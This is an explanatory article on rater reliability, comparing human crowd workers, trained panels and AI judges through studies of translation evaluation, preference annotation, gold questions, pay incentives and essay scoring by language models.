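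### Are comparisons more reliable than scores?

The usual argument for comparisons is that people find it easier to pick the better of two things than to score either one. Song and colleagues tested this by converting all three kinds of judgment into preferences and measuring agreement between the translators with Krippendorff's alpha.

| Method | Chinese–English | English–German |
|---|---|---|
| Marking errors in one translation at a time | 0.22 | 0.23 |
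| Marking errors in two translations side by side | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Picking the better of two | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Picking the better translation worked hardly better than scoring. The largest improvement came when translators saw both versions and still had to mark the errors, so the benefit may come more from seeing the answers together than from replacing scores with choices. But simple choices cost about a third less than marking errors in single translations and usually produced the same ranking of translation systems.

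Scores from AI judges also have problems. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) sampled ten scores for each answer and found that at least one in five differed from the judge's most frequent score. The scores also bunched near the top of the scale. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) cites evidence that comparisons agree with human judgments better than scores do. But it also cites evidence that comparisons make both people and AI judges more susceptible to superficial traits such as length and tone, so a rater could become more consistent by relying on those traits.

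Choices also don't record how much better one answer is than the other. P's average scores for A and D are six points apart and those for C and D only two, but D wins both comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model can recover some of this information from how often each answer wins, but only because raters are inconsistent. A rater without noise would always pick the better answer, however small the gap, so the choices would show only the order.

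Choosing the better of two answers doesn't show how good either one is. If the form has no tie option, the rater has to pick a winner even when both answers are dangerous, and the choices would stay the same if every answer improved by the same amount. A developer who needs to know whether an answer is good enough must ask raters that separately or have them compare it with an answer of known quality.

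Comparisons can also require far more judgments than scores. Scoring ten answers takes ten judgments, but comparing every pair takes 45, and with 100 answers it takes 4,950. Sorting the answers would take fewer comparisons, but it assumes the rater's choices contain no cycles. A model fitted to all the comparisons together can also use a fraction of the pairs if shared answers link them. The problem is smaller in ordinary preference data, which often contain only two answers to each prompt.

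Measuring a rater's reliability still takes a lot of data, because each repeated pair shows only whether the rater picked the same answer both times. A developer would need about 40 repeated pairs from each rater to distinguish a repeat rate of 62.5 per cent from one of 82 per cent, and even then the difference would be only about twice its standard error.

One compromise is to ask raters how much better the winner is. Song and colleagues' form for simple choices had five options, from "much better" on one side to "much better" on the other, with "about the same" in the middle. This records roughly how large the difference is, but it brings back the problem of raters using the scale differently, because one rater's "much better" may be another's "better".

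## Untrained crowd workers

Few crowds meet the conditions that tasting-panel standards assume, such as shared training and equal numbers of scores for every product. Developers can still check crowd workers, but they learn much less about each person than they would about a panellist.

### How a crowd differs from a panel

Crowd workers may get only a page of instructions, whereas panellists train together. As a result, one worker may take "helpful" to mean thorough while another takes it to mean quick to read.

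Crowd workers also rate far fewer items each. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators and crowd workers score translations, most of them produced by machines. Six professionals each scored about 7,000 English–German translations, usually of one sentence. The 276 crowd workers shared 14,180 translations, an average of 51 each. If both groups' scores varied equally, a crowd worker's average score would have a standard error about 12 times as large as a professional's.

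Each translation had scores from three professionals but only one crowd worker, so there was no way to calculate agreement among the crowd workers or compare their severity directly.

Turnover makes it hard to track individual workers over time. Ul Haq, Castilho and Graham (2025), in *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality*, hired 225 workers for one experiment through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. The workers supplied about 23,300 ratings in tasks of 100, so nearly all of them must have done a single task and left after an hour, too soon to test their ratings for drift.

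The last difference is pay, since a worker paid by the task doubles their hourly income by working twice as fast. Ul Haq and colleagues paid the platform's minimum rate for each task and nothing for work they rejected. Repeat ratings are also scarce because a second rating of an old item costs as much as a first rating of a new one.

### What twenty repeats or ten gold items can show

If a worker rates 20 answers twice and the noise is normally distributed, the 95 per cent interval for the worker's true within-rater standard deviation runs from 0.77 to 1.44 times the estimate. An estimate of 10 points on a 100-point scale is therefore compatible with a true value of 8 or 14.

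This uncertainty matters most when a developer compares many workers. If 100 workers were all equally noisy, the highest noise estimate would typically be more than twice the lowest. A developer who dropped the ten workers with the highest estimates would lose ten who were no noisier than the rest. Estimating one person's noise to within 10 per cent takes about 190 repeated items, which is more than many crowd workers rate in total. The crowd's average noise is much easier to estimate, because 100 workers with 20 repeats each provide 2,000 pairs.

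Gold items have the same problem. The table shows how many workers would pass a test, depending on how often they are right.

| Gold items | Pass mark | Right 90% of the time | Right 70% of the time | Guessing between two answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 93% pass | 38% pass | 5% pass |
| 10 | 9 | 74% pass | 15% pass | 1% pass |
| 40 | 32 | 98% pass | 11% pass | Almost none pass |

A ten-item test is enough to remove most people who guess, but not to separate good workers from mediocre ones. If half of a crowd were right 90 per cent of the time and the other half 70 per cent, 29 per cent of the workers who scored 8 or more would come from the weaker half. Raising the pass mark to 9 removes more of the weaker workers but also turns away a quarter of the good ones. A forty-item test works much better, but it would take up most of the time of a worker who rates only 51 items.

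### Damaged and repeated translations

Machine translation researchers developed direct assessment, a method that checks crowd workers while they work. Ul Haq and colleagues take its quality checks from *Can machine translation systems be evaluated by the crowd alone*, a 2017 paper by Graham, Baldwin, Moffat and Zobel. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) adopted direct assessment as its official method that year but later came to prefer professional translators.

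The worker sees a human translation, called the reference, and a second translation of the same text. They move a slider from 0 to 100 to show how well the second expresses the meaning of the first. The worker doesn't need to know the original language. In the version Ul Haq and colleagues used, about a fifth of the items were checks. Some were exact repeats of other translations in the task, and others were copies in which the researchers had replaced words at random.

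A good worker should score the damaged copies much lower than the originals and give the repeats about the same score as before. A Wilcoxon rank-sum test compares the two sets of changes. Suppose a worker's scores fall by 40, 35, 22, 18 and 9 points for five damaged copies, and by 12, 6, 3, −2 and −5 points for five repeats. The damaged copies have the four largest falls and the sixth largest. If damage made no difference to this worker's scores, an order at least this favourable would have only a 2 in 252 chance of occurring, so the worker passes easily.

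The test measures discrimination and repeatability together, much as the F ratio does. A worker like Q, who gives everything the same score, fails because the scores never fall. A failure doesn't show whether the worker missed the damage or noticed it but scored inconsistently.

An honest worker can also fail by bad luck. Suppose a worker's scores have 15 points of noise, and the worker marks damaged translations down by 20 points on average. With ten checks of each kind and a 5 per cent significance level, this worker would fail more than a third of the time. About 5 per cent of people who move the slider at random would pass.

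Finally, direct assessment converts each worker's scores to z-scores to correct for scale use.

### Who passed, and how they ranked the translations

Ul Haq and colleagues used direct assessment in two experiments with German-to-English translations. In one, workers read a reference translation and a second translation. In the other, they read the reference and listened to a computer voice speak the second translation. The researchers also looked for signs of careless or automated work, such as very short completion times, and examined workers' average score changes before accepting their tasks.

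| Experiment | Workers hired | Workers whose tasks were accepted | Workers who also passed the test | Ratings kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 225 | 47 | 42 | 4,600 of 23,300 |
| Audio | 242 | 52 | 48 | 5,300 of 26,100 |

Only about one worker in five passed. Honest workers whose ratings are noisy can also fail, so the other four in five weren't necessarily cheating. Without filtering, though, most of the ratings from these crowds would have come from people who couldn't show that they noticed randomly replaced words.

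The workers who passed then ranked nine translation systems and one human translator. The table compares some of their rankings with WMT's official 2022 ranking, which also came from a crowd using direct assessment.

| Source of the translations | Text | Audio | Official ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online-W | 1st | 4th | 2nd |
| PROMT | 3rd | 1st | 10th |
| Lan-Bridge | 9th | 9th | 1st |
| Human translator | 10th | 10th | 6th |

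The text and audio rankings were fairly similar, with a rank correlation of 0.78 across all ten sources. But their correlations with the official WMT ranking were −0.16 for text and −0.20 for audio. The researchers warn against expecting a close match, because they had only about 400 to 500 ratings per source, compared with WMT's 2,100, and many of the systems were close in quality. Still, strict filtering didn't give a ranking that another crowd would reproduce.

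Z-scores also changed the rankings greatly. In the text experiment, the system LT22 had the highest average raw score but came seventh after the correction. Lenient workers may have happened to rate more of its translations, or the correction may have removed real differences in quality. It is hard to tell which explanation is right when each worker does only one task.

The paper gives only weak evidence for its claim that audio makes ratings more reliable. Audio ratings showed significant differences between 23 of the 45 pairs of sources, and text ratings showed 21, even though there were about 13 per cent fewer text ratings. In the replication test, two rounds of audio ratings agreed slightly better with each other than text ratings agreed with audio ratings. That comparison doesn't show whether audio is more repeatable than text, because testing this would require a second round of text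 ratings.

The most worrying result is that the workers ranked the professional human translator below every machine, even though they had passed a test of whether they could spot damaged translations. Ul Haq and colleagues connect this with earlier findings that crowd workers favour literal translations. The task probably contributed too, because workers who compare a translation only with an English reference can't tell when a quite different wording is also faithful to the German. Raters of chatbot answers face a similar difficulty if they don't know the subject and can judge only whether an answer resembles what they expected.

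### What training changes

Freitag and colleagues found a similar bias in 2021. For English–German, they included a human translation worded to differ as much as possible from an existing one. On the same 0-to-6 scale, professionals ranked it third, above every machine translation system, while crowd workers ranked it fifth. For Chinese–English, professionals ranked both human translations above every machine translation system, while crowd workers ranked them second and seventh.

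The crowd also separated the English–German translations less clearly than the professionals did. Its average scores for the best and worst sources were 5.31 and 4.85, a difference of 0.46 points, compared with 1.84 for the professionals. The crowd ranked the sources in a different order too, which suggests poor discrimination in a way that a narrow spread alone would not.

Professionals differed in severity despite their training. A separate group of six professionals marked individual errors, which a formula turned into penalty points. The table shows each rater's average penalty divided by the group's average, so a higher figure means a more severe rater. The two rows cover different raters.

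| Translation | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 | Rater 5 | Rater 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 0.85 | 0.90 | 1.23 | 1.14 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Chinese–English | 0.89 | 0.91 | 1.07 | 0.71 | 1.26 | 1.16 |

The most severe Chinese–English rater gave nearly 1.8 times as many penalty points as the most lenient. Chinese–English Rater 3 was close to average overall but gave almost twice the average penalty for fluency. Each rater scored thousands of translations across all ten sources, so these differences are unlikely to be mostly luck. One advantage of a trained panel is therefore that its members' habits can be measured, whereas a crowd worker could be as severe as Rater 5 without anyone being able to tell.

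*Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026), published this month, compares three groups of people who marked errors in 600 translations from English to Russian. The experts were professional translators. The "assessors" were native Russian speakers with verified advanced English. They did not need translation experience, but they received the same training materials as the experts. The third group's marks came from WMT's own evaluation, which used a simpler procedure.

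The researchers used two experts' marks as the reference. Recall is the share of reference errors that another rater found, and precision is the share of that rater's marks that matched a reference error. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high. The last column shows how often each group picked the translation that the reference rated as the better of two.

| Group | Recall | Precision | F1 | Better translation identified |
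|---|---|---|---|---|
| A third expert | 46.8% | 44.3% | 45.5% | 75.3% |
| Assessors, two translations at once | 39.3% | 47.1% | 42.8% | 68.0% |
| Assessors, one translation at a time | 31.8% | 46.4% | 37.7% | 65.0% |
| WMT annotators | 12.3% | 61.9% | 20.6% | 42.7% |

Assessors who saw two translations at once found errors almost as well as the experts. They took a median of 5 minutes per translation and the experts took 14, while WMT annotators reportedly spent about 68 seconds. Popov and colleagues estimate that 10,000 translations would cost $6,500 with assessors and $48,920 with experts.

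This suggests that careful selection, training in the procedure and enough time can make up for much of the lack of professional experience. The assessors were in-house staff who had passed a language test, so the result may not hold for an anonymous crowd. The low F1 for WMT annotators doesn't show that they were incompetent, since they worked under different instructions and may have marked only the clearest errors, which would fit their high precision. Even the third expert matched fewer than half of the reference errors, so some marks counted as wrong here may be correct.

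### Repeats when there is no right answer

Translation errors are at least partly a matter of fact. Choices between chatbot answers often aren't, which makes it hard for an expert to check them. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, compare expert checks with repeats using a simple model. The worker judges some pairs carefully and tosses a coin for the rest. Whether the comparison is with an expert's choice or with the worker's own earlier one, the model gives:

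**chance that two choices match = ½ × (1 + share judged carefully × signal)**

For an expert check, the signal depends on how clear the pairs are. If 80 per cent of people prefer one answer and the expert has the same probability of picking it, the signal is 4 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.36, where each 0.3 is the difference between 0.8 and an even split of 0.5. For repeats, the signal is how consistent a careful worker's choices are, from 0 if they are no more consistent than coin tosses to 1 if they are always the same.

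The following figures show how many checks it takes to tell a worker who is always careful from one who is careful 80 per cent of the time, with a 5 per cent risk of mistaking either worker for the other.

| Check | Matches if always careful | Matches if careful 80% of the time | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, 80% prefer one answer | 68% | 64% | About 1,900 |
| Expert, 95% prefer one answer | 90.5% | 82% | About 190 |
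| Repeats, steadiness of 0.9 | 95% | 86% | About 110 |

An expert check on close pairs is almost useless because careful people often disagree on them. Liu, Wang and colleagues also calculated that, on three of four preference datasets, even an ideal check that used the true share of people who prefer each answer would need 100 to 500 choices per annotator. They point out that a company that could pay for so much expert time could have the experts do the annotation.

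Repeats suit preferences because they need no expert and don't penalise unusual taste. However, the model multiplies care by steadiness, so repeats can't separate the two. Someone who judges every pair carefully with a steadiness of 0.8 would match their own choices 90 per cent of the time, and so would someone with perfectly steady preferences who tosses a coin for one pair in five. To separate them, a developer would have to know how steady careful people are on these particular pairs, and steadiness probably falls when the answers are close.

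The assumption that careless workers choose at random matters even more. A worker who always picks the longer answer without reading either one would repeat every earlier choice and appear perfectly careful. The paper's comparison was calculated from existing datasets, so it doesn't show how often real workers take such shortcuts.

### Gold questions for preferences

A developer can avoid close pairs by checking workers only on pairs where nearly everyone agrees. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in a companion paper, *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, that good gold questions need a nearly certain answer and must look like ordinary questions. If workers can recognise the gold questions, they can take care only on those.

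To find such questions, the researchers ran an existing reward model on all the pairs and selected those where its predicted preference was furthest from 50 per cent. They tested this on six sets of human preferences. In most sets, among the 10 per cent of pairs the model was most certain about, its choice matched the human label more than 90 per cent of the time.

Some gold answers may be wrong. If 10 per cent of them were, a worker who always chose the better answer would match all ten gold answers only 35 per cent of the time. Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest that experts review the selected questions, which should remove many errors. They also recommend using a few tens to a hundred gold questions, since workers may find ways to game a smaller set.

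The researchers then tried gold questions with 90 people on Prolific, another platform for online workers. They compared gold questions with a common attention check that tells the worker which option to choose, such as "Please select the first option". For each kind of check, they split workers into those who passed every check and those who missed at least one, and measured how often each group's ordinary choices matched the dataset's labels. The difference between the groups was larger for gold questions than for attention checks.

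This result is evidence that following an instruction and judging two answers are different skills, but it can't show that workers who fail gold questions are careless. A careful worker with unusual tastes could also miss a gold question and match fewer of the ordinary labels. Selecting gold questions with a reward model adds to the risk of excluding such workers. If earlier raters liked long answers and the reward model learned that preference, the gold questions may screen out workers who prefer short ones.

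### Bonuses and proportional pay

Both papers also examine how a company should use these checks to set pay. They model the company and the worker as players in a game. The company announces a pay rule, then the worker decides how much care to take by weighing the expected pay against the effort. The company sees only the results of *n* checks, not the care itself.

The obvious rule is to pay a fixed bonus for passing a test. More checks make the test more accurate, but a worker who understands this can save effort by staying just above the pass mark. Some risk of failing by bad luck therefore always remains, and a worker who dislikes risk wants extra pay to accept it. Liu, Wang and colleagues prove that the company's loss from being unable to observe care directly shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n). Liu, Cai and colleagues extend the bonus result to a much wider range of tests.

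The alternative is to pay in proportion to the share of checks passed. The loss then shrinks in proportion to 1/n, the fastest rate any pay rule can achieve. Going from 25 checks to 100 would cut the loss to a quarter with proportional pay, but only to about 42 per cent with a bonus. These are long-run rates that leave out constants, so they don't show which rule is better for a worker who answers only ten checks.

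The proofs also assume that pay affects only how much care workers take. In practice, paying workers to match their earlier choices also rewards following a simple rule consistently. Paying them for correct answers to gold questions rewards guessing what most people would say, so workers with a real preference might learn to hide it.

### Workers who hand the task to an AI

A worker can also paste the two answers into a chatbot and submit its choice, or run a program that does the whole task. The checks above were mostly built to catch carelessness, so they may miss an AI model that reads every answer.

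If a worker has an AI model answer with a fixed prompt and little randomness, it will often make the same choice when a question is repeated, so the worker would look almost perfectly careful under the coin-toss model. A capable AI model should also notice randomly replaced words and obey an instruction to select the first option. Gold questions are little harder, because they are the pairs on which a reward model was most certain, and other AI models are likely to agree with it. Passing all these checks is good evidence that a person or an AI model processed the answers, but not that a person judged them.

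To guard against automation, Ul Haq and colleagues turned the written translations into images to stop workers from having a browser read them aloud. They also looked for workers who finished too fast, never moved the slider or gave every item the same score. These steps can catch a crude script but are much weaker against a program that waits a few minutes, moves the slider and uses a model that can read images. The study reports no test for AI use among the workers who passed, so we can't tell from their ratings how many did the work themselves.

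Comparing workers with one another may help detect those who copy a model's answers. Suppose two people each disagree with the majority on 20 of the same 100 pairs. They would share about 4 of those disagreements if the disagreements were unrelated, and all 20 if both people had copied the same model. Workers who don't copy will also share more than 4, because some pairs are harder than others and people can have similar tastes, so a large overlap is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove copying. The comparison also requires workers to rate many of the same pairs, which most crowds don't do.

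Undetected copying also makes a crowd look more reliable than it is. If three of the five people who judge each pair submit the same model's choices, the majority vote will always match that model's choice. Agreement among the workers will be high, and the two who read the answers themselves will look unreliable.

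## AI judges as raters

Unlike a crowd worker, an AI judge can rescore an answer for less than a cent, so developers can afford many repeats, but they still have to decide what counts as a repeat.

### Four kinds of repeat

A language model writes one word, or part of a word, at a time. At each step it gives every possible next word a probability, and the temperature setting controls how randomly it picks one. At temperature 0 it always picks the most probable word, so the same prompt should produce the same score. At higher temperatures it sometimes picks a less probable word, so the score can vary.

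A tester can repeat a rating in at least four ways:

| Repeat | What can change the score |
|---|---|
| Same prompt, temperature 0 | Only the way the provider's computers run the model |
| Same prompt, higher temperature | The random choice of words |
| Reworded prompt with the same meaning | The judge's sensitivity to phrasing |
| Same prompt, new version of the model | Anything the developer changed |

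Suppose a judge gives the score 7 a probability of 51 per cent and the score 4 a probability of 49 per cent. At temperature 0 it writes 7 every time and looks perfectly repeatable, but at temperature 1 it writes 4 almost half the time. A slightly different prompt, or the next version of the model, might shift the probabilities by two points, and the judge would then write 4 every time at temperature 0. In the study by Choi and colleagues, small changes to the prompt made judges less consistent.

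*The Coin Flip Judge?* adds two more sources of unreliability, a preference for one position and disagreement between different models.

### Repeats at temperature 0

AI judges can give different verdicts on the same comparison, even at temperature 0. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times each on identical comparisons through Google's cloud platform. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark built from real users' prompts, any two runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro disagreed on 4.9 per cent of comparisons. The changes were concentrated in close cases. Only about one comparison in eight ever got a different verdict, and two runs disagreed on those about 40 per cent of the time. The overall disagreement rate was 0.13 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 on the same benchmark, and 5 to 10 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, depending on the benchmark.

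The likely cause is that providers process many requests together. The grouping affects the order in which the computer adds numbers, and so how it rounds them. These tiny differences can decide the verdict when two verdicts are almost equally probable. Ayyagari treats this as a hypothesis and didn't test it.

Easy comparisons may explain much of Haiku's very low rate of changed verdicts in the main study. In a pilot, Haiku changed its verdict 2.9 per cent of the time, about 20 times as often as in the main study. The pilot compared answers from two similar Google models, while the main study compared every model with an early version of GPT-4, which probably made most choices obvious. Ayyagari also changed how the judge had to report its verdict, so easier comparisons may not explain the whole difference.

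High repeatability doesn't make a judge good, either. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges at temperature 0 and measured repeatability for 16 of them. Two of their results make the point:

| Judge | Reliability across repeats, MT-Bench | Share of choices for its favoured position, MT-Bench | Kappa with correct answers, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
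| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 69% | 0.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 54% | 0.84 |

Qwen was the most repeatable judge, partly because it kept favouring the answer in the same position. On JudgeBench, where each pair has an objectively better answer, it was the third worst of the 21 judges.

The newest judges in the study, such as GPT-5.4, came out in March 2026, and developers have released stronger models since. Norman and colleagues also switched off the newer models' built-in reasoning to keep the comparison even, so those models may judge differently in normal use.

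### Repeats at higher temperatures

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three judges three times each with random sampling on. The judges first labelled summaries as consistent or inconsistent with their source. They then compared pairs of chatbot conversations from MT-Bench, naming a winner or a tie. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha across each judge's runs.

| Judge | Summaries | Conversations |
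|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (a smaller, distilled version) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

Even Qwen3, the most reliable of the three judges, gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3 per cent of the conversations. Two of its runs picked at random would match at most about 74 per cent of the time, which is the figure if all the other conversations split two to one. Alpha between different people on these conversations was 0.48, so Qwen3 was only slightly more consistent across runs than people were with one another.

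Combining repeated runs can improve a noisy judge's ratings. On the summaries, Haldar and Hockenmaier compared a typical single run with a majority vote of three runs and with a run without sampling. The figures are balanced accuracy against human labels.

| Judge | Single run | Majority of three | No sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
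| Qwen3 32B | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Switching off sampling lowered performance by only 0.2 to 0.7 points compared with a single run. That is no more than the usual variation between runs, so it is weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that doing so hurts performance. Voting had a clearer effect, improving performance by 1.2 to 2.5 points. A judge without sampling can't benefit from voting, because all its votes would be the same.

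All three judges were openly available models that are now old, so the alphas are probably too pessimistic for the best current judges.

### Why averages can be steady when single scores are not

Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026) found much steadier results in *ListQA*, a benchmark published this month. Models must list facts, such as the Bruno Mars songs nominated for a particular award. A judge, GPT-OSS-120B, decides whether each item matches the reference. Answers score from 0 to 1, and a complete list with no false entries scores highest.

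The researchers rescored 9,045 answers from each of three models five times at a temperature of 0.7. Between 86 and 90 per cent of the answers got the same score in all five runs, and no model's average score changed by more than 0.0017.

The averages are steady because random errors mostly cancel out. The noise in an average is the noise in a single score divided by the square root of the number of scores, which is about 95 for 9,045 scores. If a single score has noise of 0.05, the average has noise of about 0.0005, and five runs would typically span about 0.001, much as they did here. With 20 answers, the noise in the average would be 0.011.

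A noise of 0.05 also understates how much some scores change. If only one answer in eight ever gets a different score, the noise on those answers must be about 0.14 to produce 0.05 overall. A steady average doesn't help someone who needs the right score for a particular answer.

The 86 to 90 per cent figure also includes many easy cases. Nearly 40 per cent of Claude Opus 4.6's answers scored zero, and a judge can easily give zero again to a list with no correct items.

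Averages are less steady when the models being compared are close. In Ayyagari's study, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the same top three and top five models in all ten runs. With the noisier Claude Sonnet judges, the top three or top five differed in about half of all pairs of runs.

Averaging also leaves a judge's consistent errors in place. Replacing the ListQA judge with another model moved the average for Claude Opus 4.6 by up to 0.016, which is small but 20 times the range across five runs of the original judge.

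The differences between judges can be much larger. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) had three judges score the same outputs from 0 to 1 in *MÖVE*, a benchmark for the German public sector. The standard deviation between judges was 0.10 to 0.22, depending on the criterion, or two to four times the variation from rerunning one judge. GPT-4o mini gave the lowest of the three scores for faithfulness to the source in 90 per cent of cases. It required the source to state a causal link outright, while Llama 3.3 70B accepted a reasonable inference, a difference in standards that rerunning either judge would not reveal.

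### Twelve judges and 2,377 essays

The most thorough study of AI judges' scale use is *LLM Judges as Raters*, an August 2026 preprint by the independent researcher Veerendra Kumar Sunkavalli. Twelve judges from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam. They gave each essay five marks, which added up to a total from 0 to 1,000. Eleven judges also scored 1,400 English essays from four sets in the public ASAP collection. The twelfth, Claude Sonnet 4, became unavailable to Sunkavalli partway through. Each judge scored every essay at least three times at a temperature of 0.7. The calls cost about $460 in total.

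The table shows five of the judges on the Portuguese essays.

| Judge | Average difference from the human score | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 |

All twelve correlations were between 0.47 and 0.56. Llama 3.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had almost the same correlation, but their scores for the same essays were 219 points apart on average, a difference that someone choosing a judge by correlation would miss.

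The human scores for these essays are a weak reference. They come from websites where students submit practice essays for correction, and each essay has only one set of marks, with no record of who gave them, so nobody can calculate how reliable the marks are. If they are noisy, even an excellent judge would correlate only modestly with them. The websites' correctors may also have been generous, in which case a judge that scores 100 points lower could be right. But the 219-point gap doesn't depend on the human scores, because it is between two judges.

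Sunkavalli had also planned to test whether correcting for severity would change which judges agreed best with people. A few judges next to each other in the ranking swapped places, but no swap was larger than chance could produce. The test could detect only large changes, so smaller ones remain possible.

### Comparison with trained raters

The English essays have a better reference because two trained raters scored each one. Within each set, the two raters' averages differed by 0.7 to 1.0 per cent of the scale. The averages of the most lenient and most severe AI judges differed by 15 to 33 per cent of the scale.

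This comparison exaggerates the contrast, because the two most extreme of eleven judges will usually differ more than two people do. Sunkavalli therefore also compared standard deviations, and the judges' was still 8 to 15 times as large as the humans'. But a standard deviation from two raters is a very rough estimate. If each of the two sets of human scores combines the work of several people, their individual habits would also cancel out, making trained raters look more alike than they are.

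The judges' order of severity wasn't always stable. Rewording the Portuguese instructions reversed the order of about 3 of the 55 pairs of judges, but rewording the English ones reversed about 12. Asking for one overall mark instead of five also made some judges much harsher and others more generous.

### How much of the variation was noise?

Sunkavalli also estimated the variance components for the Portuguese essays. Their square roots, in points out of 1,000, are easier to compare.

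| Source | Variance | Standard deviation | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays on the same topic | 13,716 | 117 | 56.7% |
| Judges' severity | 4,048 | 64 | 16.7% |
| Judges' own views of particular essays | 3,471 | 59 | 14.3% |
| Noise between runs | 1,877 | 43 | 7.8% |
| Topics | 836 | 29 | 3.5% |
| Judges' severity on particular topics | 245 | 16 | 1.0% |

Noise between runs of the same judge was smaller than the variation from either the judges' severity or other differences in how they judged the material. For absolute scores on one topic, generalizability theory gives a single score from one judge a reliability of 0.59. Unlimited reruns of that judge would raise this only to 0.64, while one score from each of three judges would raise it to 0.81. These figures don't account for mistakes that the judges share.

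Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 reduced the noise in the judges' scores but barely changed their severity. It removed between 38 and 100 per cent of the variance between runs, depending on the judge, and moved each judge's average score by no more than 9 points. A judge can therefore give the same scores on every run and still be severe.

Sunkavalli also tested whether the judges could predict a trained rater's scores as accurately as a second trained rater did. The best judge did so on only one of the four English sets. On another set, its typical error was 3.5 points, compared with 1.9 for the second rater.

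### What happens when the model changes

Five pairs of judges in the study were older and newer versions from the same company. In every pair, the newer version's average score for the Portuguese essays differed significantly from the older version's.

| Older version | Newer version | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
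| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 between two terms, its students' writing would seem 133 points worse even if it hadn't changed. Sonnet scored more generously after one update and much more harshly after the next, so earlier updates don't predict how later ones will change its scores.

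Sunkavalli had predicted that these changes would shift only the judges' severity, but their agreement with human scores also changed measurably in four of the five cases. All the judges ran on Amazon's cloud service, so some of the differences could come from the service's software instead of the models.

Other studies of the same models suggest that the problem isn't limited to essays. In *Articulate Intuition or Genuine Analysis?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4.6 judged peer reviews using the same prompt but assigned the labels in quite different proportions. An earlier check in that project found a kappa of only 0.09 between two rounds of labels because the prompt had changed between rounds, so testers need to record the exact prompt as well as the version number.

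A new version can also change how repeatable a judge is. In Ayyagari's study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its verdicts less often than Sonnet 4.5 on Arena-Hard, but on MT-Bench it more often changed which of two models it scored higher.

### Do judges compress the scale?

On the Portuguese essays, the AI judges scored the weakest fifth an average of 62 points above the human score and the strongest fifth an average of 216 points below it. The judges seem to use a narrower range of scores than people do.

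Noisy human scores would make even perfect AI judges look too harsh on the top-scored essays and too generous on the lowest-scored ones. Suppose an essay deserves 800 and a generous corrector gives it 900. The inflated score helps put the essay in the top fifth, and a judge that correctly gives it 800 looks 100 points too harsh. At the bottom, some essays were scored too low, so a correct judge looks too generous.

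The English essays allow a fairer test because Sunkavalli sorted them by the first trained rater's scores and then compared the judges with the second rater. If the first rater happened to score an essay too high, the second is no more likely to score it too high than any other essay, so these chance errors no longer distort the comparison.

On two of the four sets, all eleven judges still compressed the scale. On a third there was no compression, and on the fourth, which contained long stories, the typical judge spread its scores more widely than the trained rater did. AI judges therefore compress the scale on some tasks, but not in general. The Portuguese figures of +62 and −216 are probably too large.

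### Correcting judges with anchor essays

Sunkavalli tested several ways of correcting the judges with human-scored anchor essays. Each method estimated a correction from the anchors and applied it to 400 other essays. The error is the root mean square difference from the human score, averaged over the judges.

| Correction | Anchor essays | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 |
| Subtract the judge's average difference | 10 | 167 |
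| Subtract the judge's average difference | 30 | 162 |
| Subtract the judge's average difference | 100 | 160 |
| Fit a straight line | 100 | 154 |
| Match percentiles | 100 | 178 |

Ten anchor essays give about three-quarters of the improvement that 100 give, because estimating an average doesn't take many essays. Matching percentiles does worse than subtracting the average, probably because it requires estimating the whole shape of the scale from the same 100 essays.

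A typical error of 160 points is still large. Part of it comes from how judges assess particular essays, and correcting for scale use can't remove that part. Another part comes from errors in the human scores. The data don't show how large each part is.

With a pass mark of 600, 56 per cent of all essays initially passed with the human corrector but failed with Nova Lite. Correction with 100 anchors reduced this to 10 per cent, but Nova Lite now passed another 16 per cent of essays that the human had failed, so the two still disagreed about one essay in four.

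Anchors can also show whether a new version of a judge is more or less severe. The tester has both versions score the same essays and checks whether the average difference is larger than chance would explain. This requires no human scores, because it compares the judge only with its earlier version. With 20 anchors, the test detected four of the five version changes at least 86 per cent of the time. Detecting the fifth, a 19-point change in Opus, required about 100 anchors.

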